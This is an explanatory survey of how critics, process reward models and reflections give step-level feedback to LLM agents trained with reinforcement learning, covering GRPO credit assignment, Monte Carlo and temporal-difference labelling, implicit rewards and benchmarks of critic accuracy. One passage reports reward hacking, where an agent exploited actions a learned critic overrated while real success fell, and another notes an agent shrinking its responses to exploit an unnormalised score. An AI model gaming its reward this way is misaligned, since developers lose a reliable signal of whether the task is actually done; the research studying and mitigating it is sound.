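# Critics and reflection as sources of intermediate feedback for LLM agents

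## Why does an agent need feedback before a task ends?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by acting in an environment, such as a code repository, a website or a simulated household, and reading the results. Most tasks take many rounds of this. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt at a task a reward and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For many tasks, the only dependable reward comes at the end. Critics and reflection supply feedback sooner or in more detail. A critic is a model that scores or comments on an agent's steps or attempts, and a reflection is a model's written diagnosis of a past attempt.

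### One bug, forty steps

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software library. It searches the code for the function mentioned in the bug report and reads the files that call it. It writes a short script that reproduces the error, edits the source and runs the existing tests. One test now fails, so the agent edits the source again, and after forty responses it submits a patch. Each response and the output the environment returns make up one step (many papers call this a "turn"). The full record, from the bug report to the last step, is the trajectory.

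When the agent finishes its patch, a test suite runs on it, and the attempt earns an outcome reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains bug-fixing agents on this kind of pass-or-fail reward. Forty steps is an ordinary length for such an attempt. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and similar issues from GitHub. When the models had the full set of tools and a planning aid, the median attempt took 33 to 74 steps, depending on the model.

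So the agent gets one number for some forty decisions. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *TSR*, give a smaller example from online shopping. An agent searches for the right item, opens its page, picks the right colour and then fails to click the buy button. Its reward is zero, the same as if it had searched for the wrong item. Working out which steps were responsible for an outcome is called credit assignment. The problem is much older than language models. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use Marvin Minsky's statement of it from 1961.

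### What a step is worth

Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for what a step contributes. Call the situation before a step the state *s*; for an agent this is usually the history of everything it has done and read so far. The value of the state is the average outcome reward *R* that the agent would earn if it carried on from there many times:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

The action value is the same average for the case where the agent first takes a particular action *a* and then carries on as usual:

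$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a]$$

The advantage is the difference, that is, how much better this action is than what the agent does on average in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The notation follows Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods for language models up to July 2026.

When the reward is 1 or 0, value and action value are chances of success. Suppose that after step 12 the agent would fix the bug in 40 of 100 continuations, and that opening the parser file next would raise this to 55. Opening the file then has an advantage of 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15. Both chances depend on how the agent behaves afterwards, so the same step can be more valuable to an agent that can use what it finds in the file.

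Some mistakes permanently reduce the value to zero. Djuhera and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An early push jams a box against a wall, and the agent circles until the episode ends. Every step after that push has an advantage of zero because nothing the agent does can change the outcome, so the failure is due entirely to the push and whatever led up to it.

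### How GRPO spreads one outcome over every step

Nobody knows these quantities for a real agent, so training has to estimate them. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the value, typically one about as large as the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which needs no such model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of attempt *i* is

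$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

and every token of the attempt receives this number. Every step of the attempt therefore receives it too.

Suppose four attempts at the bug end with outcomes 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and each outcome is 0.5 away from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) divides these differences by the population standard deviation, which is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the sample standard deviation they are ±0.87, and in FC-SWE, which compares each attempt with the others in its group, they would be about ±1.15. In all three cases, the signs are the same and the advantage is uniform within each attempt.

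Suppose the third attempt took only ten steps. In nine of them, the agent found the right file, reproduced the error and wrote a correct repair. In the other, it changed a default setting that another module relies on, and the tests failed. All ten steps get −1, so training discourages the search that found the right file as strongly as the careless edit. The first attempt succeeded, so any wasted steps in it, such as rereading a file for no reason, get +1.

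Real trajectories mix correct and incorrect steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories in four kinds of task, from answering questions with a search tool to customer service. Depending on the kind of task, 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful ones were wrong. The figures for correct steps in failed attempts are, if anything, low, because the labelling rule also marks as wrong any later step that depends on an uncorrected mistake. The same rule complicates their conclusion that failure comes from an accumulation of mistakes and seldom from a single one, since one early error can produce a long run of "wrong" labels.

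GRPO works because its errors in crediting individual steps average out over many attempts. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so they eventually collect more credit than blame. But this can take a lot of attempts. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, while attempts in which the agent reproduces the bug before editing succeed 60% of the time. In large groups, that step receives +1 in 60% of the attempts that contain it and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.2. The standard deviation is almost 1, so it takes roughly a hundred attempts containing the step before the average is two standard errors above zero. Most single steps probably affect success less than this one, so they would need even more attempts.

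Longer tasks make this worse, though it is uncertain by how much. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse for a 100-step task than for a one-step answer, but cautions elsewhere in the survey that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. Zhang also reports that agents trained on outcomes alone drifted into repeating the same safe actions, a failure that an earlier study of agent training named the "echo trap". This example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

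A different weakness appears when all attempts in a group end alike. If the outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 0, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick proved that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a task is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is largest for an even split and vanishes when the outcomes agree. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability

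$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a task that the agent solves one time in twenty, this comes to about 66% of groups of eight. The estimated share is 44% for groups of the same size on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

An untrained agent can do even worse. In the first round of training by Fan, Zheng and colleagues, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shop. Yet the failed attempts included useful steps. In one household task where all eight attempts failed, their critic gave high scores to opening the fridge and the microwave and to picking up a potato, and scores near zero to commands that had no effect. The outcome reward could not distinguish these steps from commands that had no effect, except through a small penalty that the training software applied to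 invalid commands.

### How long the tasks are

Zhang's survey collects typical lengths. The first row is for comparison, and the third row is WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

| Setting | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to 30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld (and WebShop) | 5 to 20 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| WebArena | 10 to 30 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| SWE-bench | 20 to 100 or more | 100,000 to 500,000 or more |

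These are rough ranges. A lost ALFWorld agent can use up a fifty-step limit, and some coding sessions far exceed the range in the last row. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps sending corrections and new requirements, reports one session of over 1,000 agent steps. An ALFWorld task takes no more tokens than a hard mathematics problem, but the environment responds after each action, and a poor choice at step 2 may not show its effect until step 18.

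### Why agent steps are harder to check than lines of a proof

The obvious remedy is to judge each step, which is often feasible in mathematics. A reader can check whether one line of algebra follows from the line before. Steps can also be judged automatically by having the model complete a half-finished solution many times and counting how often the answer is right. The share of right answers estimates the value of the state. This works because the text written so far is very nearly the whole state.

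Much of the state is hidden from an agent. It sees the results of a database query but not the database itself, and it sees only the files it opens. A step that looks foolish afterwards may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, and a critic that reads only the trajectory lacks the same information. Zhang proves that in the worst case such a critic cannot tell whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose a server has two hidden modes, and an agent happens to retry its request whenever the server is in the first mode and never in the second. Every attempt succeeds. Retrying may be necessary in the first mode and safe in both, or it may never be necessary and be fatal in the second. The logs would be identical in either case, and more logs of the same kind would not help. The agent would have to try the other action in the same mode to find out.

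Labeling a step by running new continuations from it requires replay, which takes a lot of time and compute. To continue from step 20 of a trajectory, one has to restore the files, running processes and logged-in sessions to their state at that step. A code repository in a sealed container is one of the easier cases, and FC-SWE resets the repository to its starting point after each failed attempt. Restoring the state at all forty steps of a trajectory and running eight continuations from each would take 320 further partial attempts to label that one trajectory. On the live web, replay may be impossible because pages change, requests time out and sent emails can't be taken back. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) contrasts mathematical reasoning, where the effect of writing the next line is known in advance, with agent tasks, where the effects of actions are uncertain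 and a search that lists future states and picks the best therefore becomes impractical.

Exploration also makes steps hard to judge. An agent that opens a file and learns that the bug is elsewhere has not moved the repair forward, but it has not made a mistake either. Fan, Chen and colleagues therefore added a neutral label to "correct" and "wrong" for reasonable steps with little effect, such as following a valid link that returns an error. Two trained annotators, who could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. So people can judge most agent steps, given time and an answer key. An agent in the middle of a task has neither, and paying experts to label every trajectory in a training run would be too expensive. The main problem in building a critic is finding an affordable source of step labels.

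### Scores, texts and their uses

Feedback on a step can be a number or text. A process reward model is a critic trained to give each step a numerical score, which Choudhury treats as an estimate of the action value *Q*. A program can add this score to an advantage, rank candidates by it or compare it with a threshold. But a score of 0.1 on the careless edit doesn't show which module the edit broke.

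A reflection can name the module and suggest leaving the default setting alone. The information it needs is often already available, because the output of a failing test contains error messages that the outcome reward of 0 leaves out. Liufu and colleagues give the agent this output and the failed patch for its next attempt. The weakness of written feedback is that a model has to read it and act on it, and it may be wrong. *My FAULT* (2026) criticizes earlier work on written analyses of finished trajectories for not checking the analyses' claims about errors.

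Scores and text are both useful in training and at run time. In training, a score can adjust the credit given to single steps alongside the outcome, and text can help correct training data or become something for the model to imitate. At run time, a reflection on a failed attempt can guide the next one, as in the Reflexion method of 2023, and a score can be used to select the best of several candidate actions or finished attempts. A score can also be used to decide when to abandon an attempt that looks hopeless, or when to stop sampling because one attempt looks good enough. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single critic for coding agents to choose trajectories for training, rank finished attempts and stop early. Stopping requires the most from the score, because a fixed threshold works only if a score of 0.2 means about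 the same chance of success on every bug. To rank attempts at one bug, a critic only has to order them correctly.

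## How is a critic that scores single steps built?

A critic that scores steps needs step labels or a substitute, and their source determines what the scores mean. A score may estimate the chance that the attempt will succeed from that point, how much the step raised that chance, or only how sensible the step looks. Zhang warns against grouping such quantities together as "credit".

### Labels from people

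Process reward models, whose scores estimate whether a step is correct, became well known in mathematics. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on human judgements of single solution steps. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of judgements as about 800,000. AgentProcessBench has about 1% as many expert labels. Most builders of agent critics therefore look for labels that a program can produce.

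### Averaging the outcomes of many attempts

The cheapest automatic label for a step is the outcome of the attempts that contained it. Choudhury built a critic this way in 2025 under the name AgentPRM. Training runs in rounds of three stages:

1. The current agent attempts the training tasks many times. A program files each attempt under every pair of state *s* and action *a* that occurred in it.
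2. A critic learns to predict the average outcome for each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to prefer actions that the critic scores highly, and the improved agent starts the next round.

The training target for a pair is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that passed through the pair, *t* is the step at which an attempt did so, and $r_k$ is the reward at step *k*, which is zero until the end. The discount factor γ, when it is below 1, makes an early success worth more than a late one. With γ = 1 the target is simply the share of these attempts that succeeded. If the agent opened the parser file after the same history in four attempts and three of them fixed the bug, the target is 0.75. An average over random samples like this is called a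 Monte Carlo estimate.

The critic $Q_\phi$ then minimizes a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}\log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat{Q})\log\bigl(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\bigr)\right]$$

For a given pair, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The score therefore represents the chance of success (discounted if γ is below 1), provided the agent keeps acting as it did during data collection.

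The state is the whole history of the attempt, and two attempts rarely share a history for long, so there is often little to average. Choudhury mentions that far fewer states came up several times than once. For a state-action pair that occurred only once, the "average" is the outcome of a single attempt, which is no more information than GRPO uses. Any real averaging then has to come from the critic learning to give similar scores to similar histories.

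Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both agent and critic. The starting agent had already learned from example attempts. The table gives success rates on 134 unseen games for the agent alone and with best-of-16 selection, in which the agent proposes 16 actions at every step and takes the highest-scoring one.

| Agent | Alone | Best of 16 |
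|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The last gain from selection, from 88.1% to 91.0%, amounts to four of the 134 games. GPT-4o solved 65.7% with the same prompt and no training. Choudhury did not compare the agent with one trained on outcomes alone, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic and how much from further training.

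In one run with a critic trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the critic's reward on held-out tasks kept rising. The agent had found actions that the critic overrated, which is known as reward hacking. This is a particular danger here because the critic has learned only from the previous agent's behaviour. Choudhury penalizes the new agent for behaving very differently from the previous one and retrains the critic every round. Using several critics, each trained on a different part of the data, failed to detect the problem because all their rewards rose together.

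Critics trained on few attempts are also noisy. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. To fix this, Choudhury mixed the target with the advantage of each action under an older reference agent, estimated from 70,000 attempts. Training then became stable and success reached 82%, although the reference agent solved only 65%. Choudhury also tried training on comparisons between actions taken in the same state, which should be easier to judge than absolute values. This made little difference, perhaps because few states had more than one recorded action.

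Besides the critic, the agent's limited exploration held back the first round, because a good score is of little use for an action the agent never tries. With the same critic, peak success rose from 73.9% to 82% when half the training states came from an expert's attempts, and to 84% when a temporary instruction told the agent to try different strategies.

Choudhury's variant InversePRM uses expert demonstrations instead of an outcome reward. The critic learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's by how its score changes from one step to the next, so a high score means roughly that a step leads where the expert would go. With 10,000 demonstrations, the agent reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for plain imitation of the same demonstrations and 91.0% for the expert. The method requires an expert, in this case a larger model trained with feedback from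 GPT-4o.

### Is the chance of success the right thing to measure?

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that Monte Carlo labels do not measure whether a step is itself correct. A wrong line of algebra gets a high label if the model usually corrects the error later, and a correct line gets a low label if the model usually makes a mistake afterwards.

Their alternative also learns from outcomes alone. For each partial solution, the critic estimates the probability $p_t$ that it already contains an error. Training fits a weighted average of these probabilities to the final result. The weights are proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, so the highest probabilities count most, and α controls how strongly they dominate. When Jia and colleagues used only the highest probability, the critic learned to judge finished solutions but gave similar values to all the incomplete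 ones.

The method assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right. That is reasonable in mathematics, where the method was tested, but it transfers poorly to agents. The successful attempts in AgentProcessBench also contained wrong steps, and an agent that edits the wrong file can often restore it. For choosing an agent's next action, the chance of success is probably the more useful quantity, even though it gives less information about where the mistake was.

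### What fresh continuations cost

Grouping existing attempts by the steps they contain takes almost no extra computation, but true averages for late steps require new continuations. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProAct* that a 4-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason and act once. At that speed, running eight continuations from every step of a forty-step attempt, about 6,000 steps in total, would take five to ten hours if they ran one after another.

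Yu and colleagues let a random player finish the attempts instead. In the number puzzle 2048, this produces over 1,000 continuations in less than three seconds. The score then measures how well random play would do from that point, which was informative enough to improve training with both PPO and GRPO in 2048 and Sokoban. This method would not work for the software bug, since random edits almost never repair anything.

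PROVER, described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), saves continuations in another way, by measuring the advantage of only one segment of an attempt. A language model reads the attempt and picks the segment, and fresh continuations measure its advantage. The model's opinion doesn't enter into the measurement, so a poor choice mainly wastes compute.

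### Learning from the critic's own next prediction

Temporal-difference learning labels a step with the critic's estimate for the state the step led to, so it needs no fresh continuations. If the critic estimates a 55% chance of success once the parser file is open, the label for opening the file is 0.55, whatever the agent does later in that attempt. Only the last step gets its label directly from the outcome. As training repeats, the outcome comes to influence the labels of earlier and earlier steps.

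Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, applied this to language agents with whole responses as the unit. They train one predictor for the action value *Q* and another for the state value *V*. The first minimizes

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\bigr)^2\right]$$

where *s′* is the state after the response. To keep the target steady, *V(s′)* comes from a copy of the predictor that changes slowly. The second predictor learns to match the average *Q* of the responses that the agent would give now. Old attempts therefore remain usable after the agent has changed: the record supplies what the environment did, and the current agent supplies what it would do next. PPO has to discard such data.

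In Twenty Questions, an agent tries to find a hidden word, one of 157 possibilities, and loses a point for each question that does not name it. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring the average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. ArCHer's hundredfold reduction in samples comes from this one word game, with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, as the agent.

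The method's weakness is that any error in the critic's estimate becomes part of the label for the preceding step. Zhou and colleagues guard against overestimates by training two copies of each predictor and using the lower value. ArCHer still improved more slowly at first than a rival method that used its critic only to choose among a fixed agent's responses. They attribute this to the time the critic needs to become accurate.

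### Two attempts, labelled both ways

Suppose two short attempts at the bug begin with the same step, finding the right file. In attempt A, the agent then reproduces the error and makes a correct repair, and the tests pass. In attempt B, it reads the changelog, which is harmless. It then changes the default setting that another module relies on, and the tests fail.

Suppose also that the critic has learned from other attempts. It puts the chance of success at 0.50 once the agent has found the file, at 0.60 once it has also reproduced the error, and at 0.50 if it has read the changelog instead. With γ = 1, the labels are:

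| Step | Averaged outcomes | Critic's next prediction | Mixture, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the file (A and B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 in A, 0.05 in B |
| A: reproduce the error | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| A: repair the fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: read the changelog | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| B: change the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging handles the shared step well, but it penalizes reading the changelog for the bad edit that followed. More attempts through the same state would correct this. The critic avoids the mistake with only these two attempts, because its predicted chance of success stays at 0.50 after the changelog is read and falls to zero only after the bad edit. This works only because the predictions were good. An untrained critic that predicted 0.50 everywhere would also have labelled the useful reproduction 0.50.

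The last column uses the compromise that Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) chose in *AgentPRM*, a different system from Choudhury's with the same name. Write $Q_t$ for the critic's current prediction after step *t*. The surprise at that step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

(at the last step the middle term drops out, since nothing follows), and the label adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

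$$\hat{Q}_t = Q_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the predictions cancel and every step's label equals the outcome. A smaller λ gives the predictions more weight. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which keeps the labels close to the outcome on short tasks, as the table shows. On a forty-step attempt, the outcome's weight in the first step's label would be only 0.95³⁹, or about 14%.

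### How much do temporal differences save?

Xi and colleagues' critic estimates the chance of success, which they call promise. A second term in its loss makes the change in score from one step to the next match the change in the labels. They call this progress. In their example, an agent has to leave a web page to log in before it can comment there, a necessary step that appears to lead away from the goal. Results dropped when they removed the progress term.

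The critic was tested with beam search, which tries several actions from each state and keeps the most promising branches. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the widest search, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop, when it used this critic. It solved 57.0% with a critic trained to judge whole attempts and 54.5% with one that copied the outcome onto every step. In TextCraft, a crafting game, it solved 56.7%, 43.3% and 44.3%, in the same order. In the grid world BabyAI, the new critic was hardly better than the one with copied outcomes (89.8 against 89.1). Each test had about 100 tasks, so small differences mean little.

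Xi and colleagues report a more than eightfold gain in compute efficiency, based on how many attempts best-of-N selection needs with their critic and with the two simpler ones. The saving in labelling is smaller. Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens as their temporal-difference method on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on BabyAI and 1.5 times as many on school mathematics problems. The temporal-difference critic also did better on all three, for example 76.0% against 70.5% in the widest search on WebShop.

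The saving is modest because the tasks are short. The Monte Carlo method ran 16 continuations from each step of one attempt, while the other method ran 16 complete attempts. If an attempt has *T* steps that each take the same compute, the Monte Carlo method uses roughly *T*/2 times as much compute as the other. WebShop attempts had at most six steps. For a forty-step coding task, the ratio would be about 20, if one could restore the repository at every step.

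The quality comparison is less convincing than the token count, because Xi and colleagues labelled a step 1 if any of its 16 Monte Carlo continuations succeeded, instead of averaging the results. A step with a 20% chance of success then gets a 1 about 97% of the time, and a step with a 60% chance almost always does, so the labels barely distinguish steps that a critic should learn to tell apart. Temporal differences might still do better than averaged Monte Carlo results, but this experiment does not test that.

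### Critics with access to the answer

During training, the developer often has information that the agent will never have, such as a reference solution. Giving this information to the critic makes judging easier, and the agent can still work without it after training.

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a task in which an agent and a simulated user write a Python function together. The agent gets a vague description and has up to ten rounds to ask about details. Only the simulated user and the critic have the reference code. Ten hidden tests decide the outcome.

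The critic is a language model, and its score for a response is the average change in log-probability per token relative to a frozen copy of its starting version:

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{l} \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{l} \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the response with its *L* tokens, and *c* is the reference code. Zhou and colleagues train the critic on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the scores of the better attempt add up to more than those of the worse one. They interpret the resulting scores as advantages. But the loss constrains only the sums, so a single score may not equal the change in the chance of success.

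With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained agent passed all ten tests in 40.4% of tasks, the same as GPT-4o. A method that learned from the same kind of pairs without a critic reached 34.4%. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the reference code from the critic, success fell to 31.2%, which is lower than with no critic. A critic with an ordinary numerical output layer instead of log-probabilities gave 36.2%, and one without the division by *L* gave 3.6%, because the agent learned to write shorter and shorter responses.

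This approach requires a reference solution for every training task, a second model about as large as the agent, and enough data to train it. With only 3,000 training samples, the method without a critic still performed better. But training needed no conversations beyond the 15,000 already recorded.

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does not train its critic. The critic is a frozen language model, the same size as the agent, that receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's complete attempt, and marks each search as good or bad. The good searches split a total score of 1 equally, so each one scores lower when there are more of them. Bad searches score 0. If two of three searches were good, the step scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

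The trained 3-billion-parameter agent gave exactly the right answer 34.3% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions that require several searches. Search-R1, which trains the same base model on outcomes, scored 19.4%. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 38.4% and 35.5%. Some of the benefit was stability, since training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 steps.

These marks reflect how plausible each step looks in hindsight. The model judges whether a search turned up useful evidence or misled the agent, which partly depends on what the search engine returned, so a sensible query with unlucky results can get a bad mark. The method needs only a correct answer for each question and one more language model pass over each attempt, with no continuations.

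### Scores inferred from a model's probabilities

The log-probability ratio in SWEET-RL can also serve as a step reward without a reference solution. Researchers call such a score an implicit reward, because no part of the model outputs it directly. Wang and colleagues use it in a method called ITPO for conversations between an assistant and a user. The reward for response *k* is

$$\mathcal{R}^k = \beta \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^{k,t} \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{k,t} \mid \cdot)}$$

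where $y^{k,t}$ is token *t* of the response, the dot stands for everything before it, and β is a scaling constant. Training adjusts the critic $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum over all responses, passed through the logistic function, predicts the outcome. The sum is therefore the log-odds of success, and one response's reward is its contribution to them. In other words, the score is meant to measure progress.

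Say a conversation has three responses with rewards of 2.0, −0.5 and 0.5. The total is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% chance of success. Because the scale of these numbers drifts during training, Wang and colleagues also propose a normalized version. It converts the rewards into shares that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the actual outcome. At the simplest setting, the shares are 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17. If the conversation failed, all three responses get zero.

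Rewards for single tokens were erratic, with high values moving between words like "with" and "please" from one update to the next. Their sums over whole responses stabilized much sooner. In one tutoring conversation, the response that cleared up an ambiguity ranked highest from the twentieth update on. Wang and colleagues report better results than with outcome rewards alone in tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, all with simulated users.

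*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies implicit rewards to agents in a method called iStar, which alternates between updating the critic and updating the agent. Implicit rewards need only outcomes, not human labels or extra continuations, but they require a second language model during training and a frozen reference model to compare it with. How the outcome is split among steps also depends on a theoretical result about this kind of model, not on measurements of single steps.

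*RELACE* (2026) uses the agent's own probabilities instead of training a critic. A frozen copy of the agent computes the probability of each past action twice, once in the original context and once with the outcome added. The ratio of the two probabilities indicates how relevant the action was to the outcome. This should work because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio after a success would equal *Q(s,a)*/*V(s)* if the probabilities were exact. For the parser file, that is 0.55/0.40, or about 1.4. A language model's probabilities given the outcome are not exact conditional probabilities, so in practice the ratio is closer to a judgement of plausibility. The method requires one additional scoring pass over existing text.

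### A critic that writes its own criteria

These scores come without reasons, except where a judging model explains its score. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that first writes a short rubric for the current step. The criteria may include whether an early search query targets the right person, or whether the evidence supports a final answer. The critic then rates the step from −1 to 1 on each of three criteria and averages the ratings to get the step score.

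To get started, the critic imitates rubrics and ratings written by GPT-5.4. The attempts come from a deliberately weaker model, GPT-4o mini, because a near-perfect one would supply too few bad steps to learn from. After that, the critic and the agent train on the same new attempts. The critic's loss is

$$\left(\sum_t s_t - R\right)^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps the wording of the rubrics close to the original style. Here $s_t$ is the score of step *t* and *R* is the outcome, 0 or 1. The scores have to add up to the outcome, so each one represents a step's contribution to it. In a failed attempt they have to add up to zero, and a good search can keep a positive score only if other steps go negative. The loss does not say how to divide the total. For a successful three-step attempt, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 fit as well as 0, 0 and 1. The choice between them has to come from the GPT-5.4 ratings and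 from regularities across many attempts.

ARCO gave more exactly correct answers than the next-best method in all six settings (three sets of search questions, each with two base models), leading by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Each test had 500 questions, so the smallest lead is four questions. The critic of Xi and colleagues, also tested, stayed frozen while the agent trained. It did worse than Search-R1, which uses a plain outcome reward, in five of the six settings.

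Tian and colleagues designed ARCO around the plausible idea that a frozen critic becomes outdated as the agent changes. Their ablations do not isolate this effect, because none of them kept the critic frozen. The variants removed the rubric text, replaced the criteria for each step with fixed ones, or hid the earlier steps from the critic. Fixed criteria lowered the share of correct answers on one set from 42.8% to 38.0%, which supports writing new criteria for each step.

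The rubrics are at least partly about the steps they accompany. Given a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, GPT-4o mini matched the rubric to the right action 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More criteria did not help, since rubrics with nine criteria still covered only about three distinct themes. ARCO takes more compute than training an agent on outcomes because it trains two models and the critic must write and score a rubric at every step. A small critic may be enough, since a 0.6-billion-parameter critic did as well as a 4-billion-parameter one on the one set where Tian and colleagues varied the critic's size.

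## How accurate are critics, and do their scores work as probabilities?

Most builders of the critics above tested them indirectly, by measuring how much they helped an agent improve. A direct test needs steps whose quality people have already judged. AgentProcessBench provides 1,000 trajectories with expert step labels for this purpose. To collect the trajectories, Fan, Chen and colleagues had five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempt 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several searches), GAIA (research questions with web tools), BFCL (calls to software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service).

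### Finding the first wrong step

The critic under test reads a whole trajectory and labels each step correct, neutral or wrong. Step accuracy is the share of labels that match the experts'. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the critic and the experts name the same first wrong step, or agree that there is none. Fan, Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, including these:

| Critic | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
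|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

The experts marked about 63% of all steps correct, so a critic that approved every step would have a step accuracy of about 63%. Qwen3-4B does worse than that, and the best open model is only about six points better. The top score, Gemini's 81.6%, leaves little room for improvement, since a separate group of annotators who relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing any model's suggestions matched only 84.1% of the original labels.

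First-error accuracy is harder to raise. Even the best critic is right on only 65.8% of trajectories, and that figure probably overstates how many real errors it finds, because the score also counts correct approvals of attempts without errors. Fan, Chen and colleagues closely examined the mistakes of two models and found that both approved too many steps. The models had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

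*AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that models come within one step of the correct step much more often than they name it exactly. One likely reason is that some models pick the output that reveals an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. In the software example, such a critic would pick the failed test run instead of the edit to the default setting. That is close enough for a person reading the log, but in training it would penalize the wrong step.

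Longer tasks are probably harder to judge. The trajectories in AgentProcessBench average 3 to 16 steps, depending on the benchmark and the outcome. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had language models pick the better of two trajectories. Their accuracy fell sharply with length and collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens, while a typical SWE-bench attempt has at least 100,000.

### Training a critic on final judgments alone

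Step labels can train a critic as well as test it. GRPO training on 800 of the trajectories, with step accuracy as the reward, raised a critic's accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Some of this gain may come only from the critic learning how often each label occurs, since its initial accuracy was probably lower than it would have been if it had approved every step.

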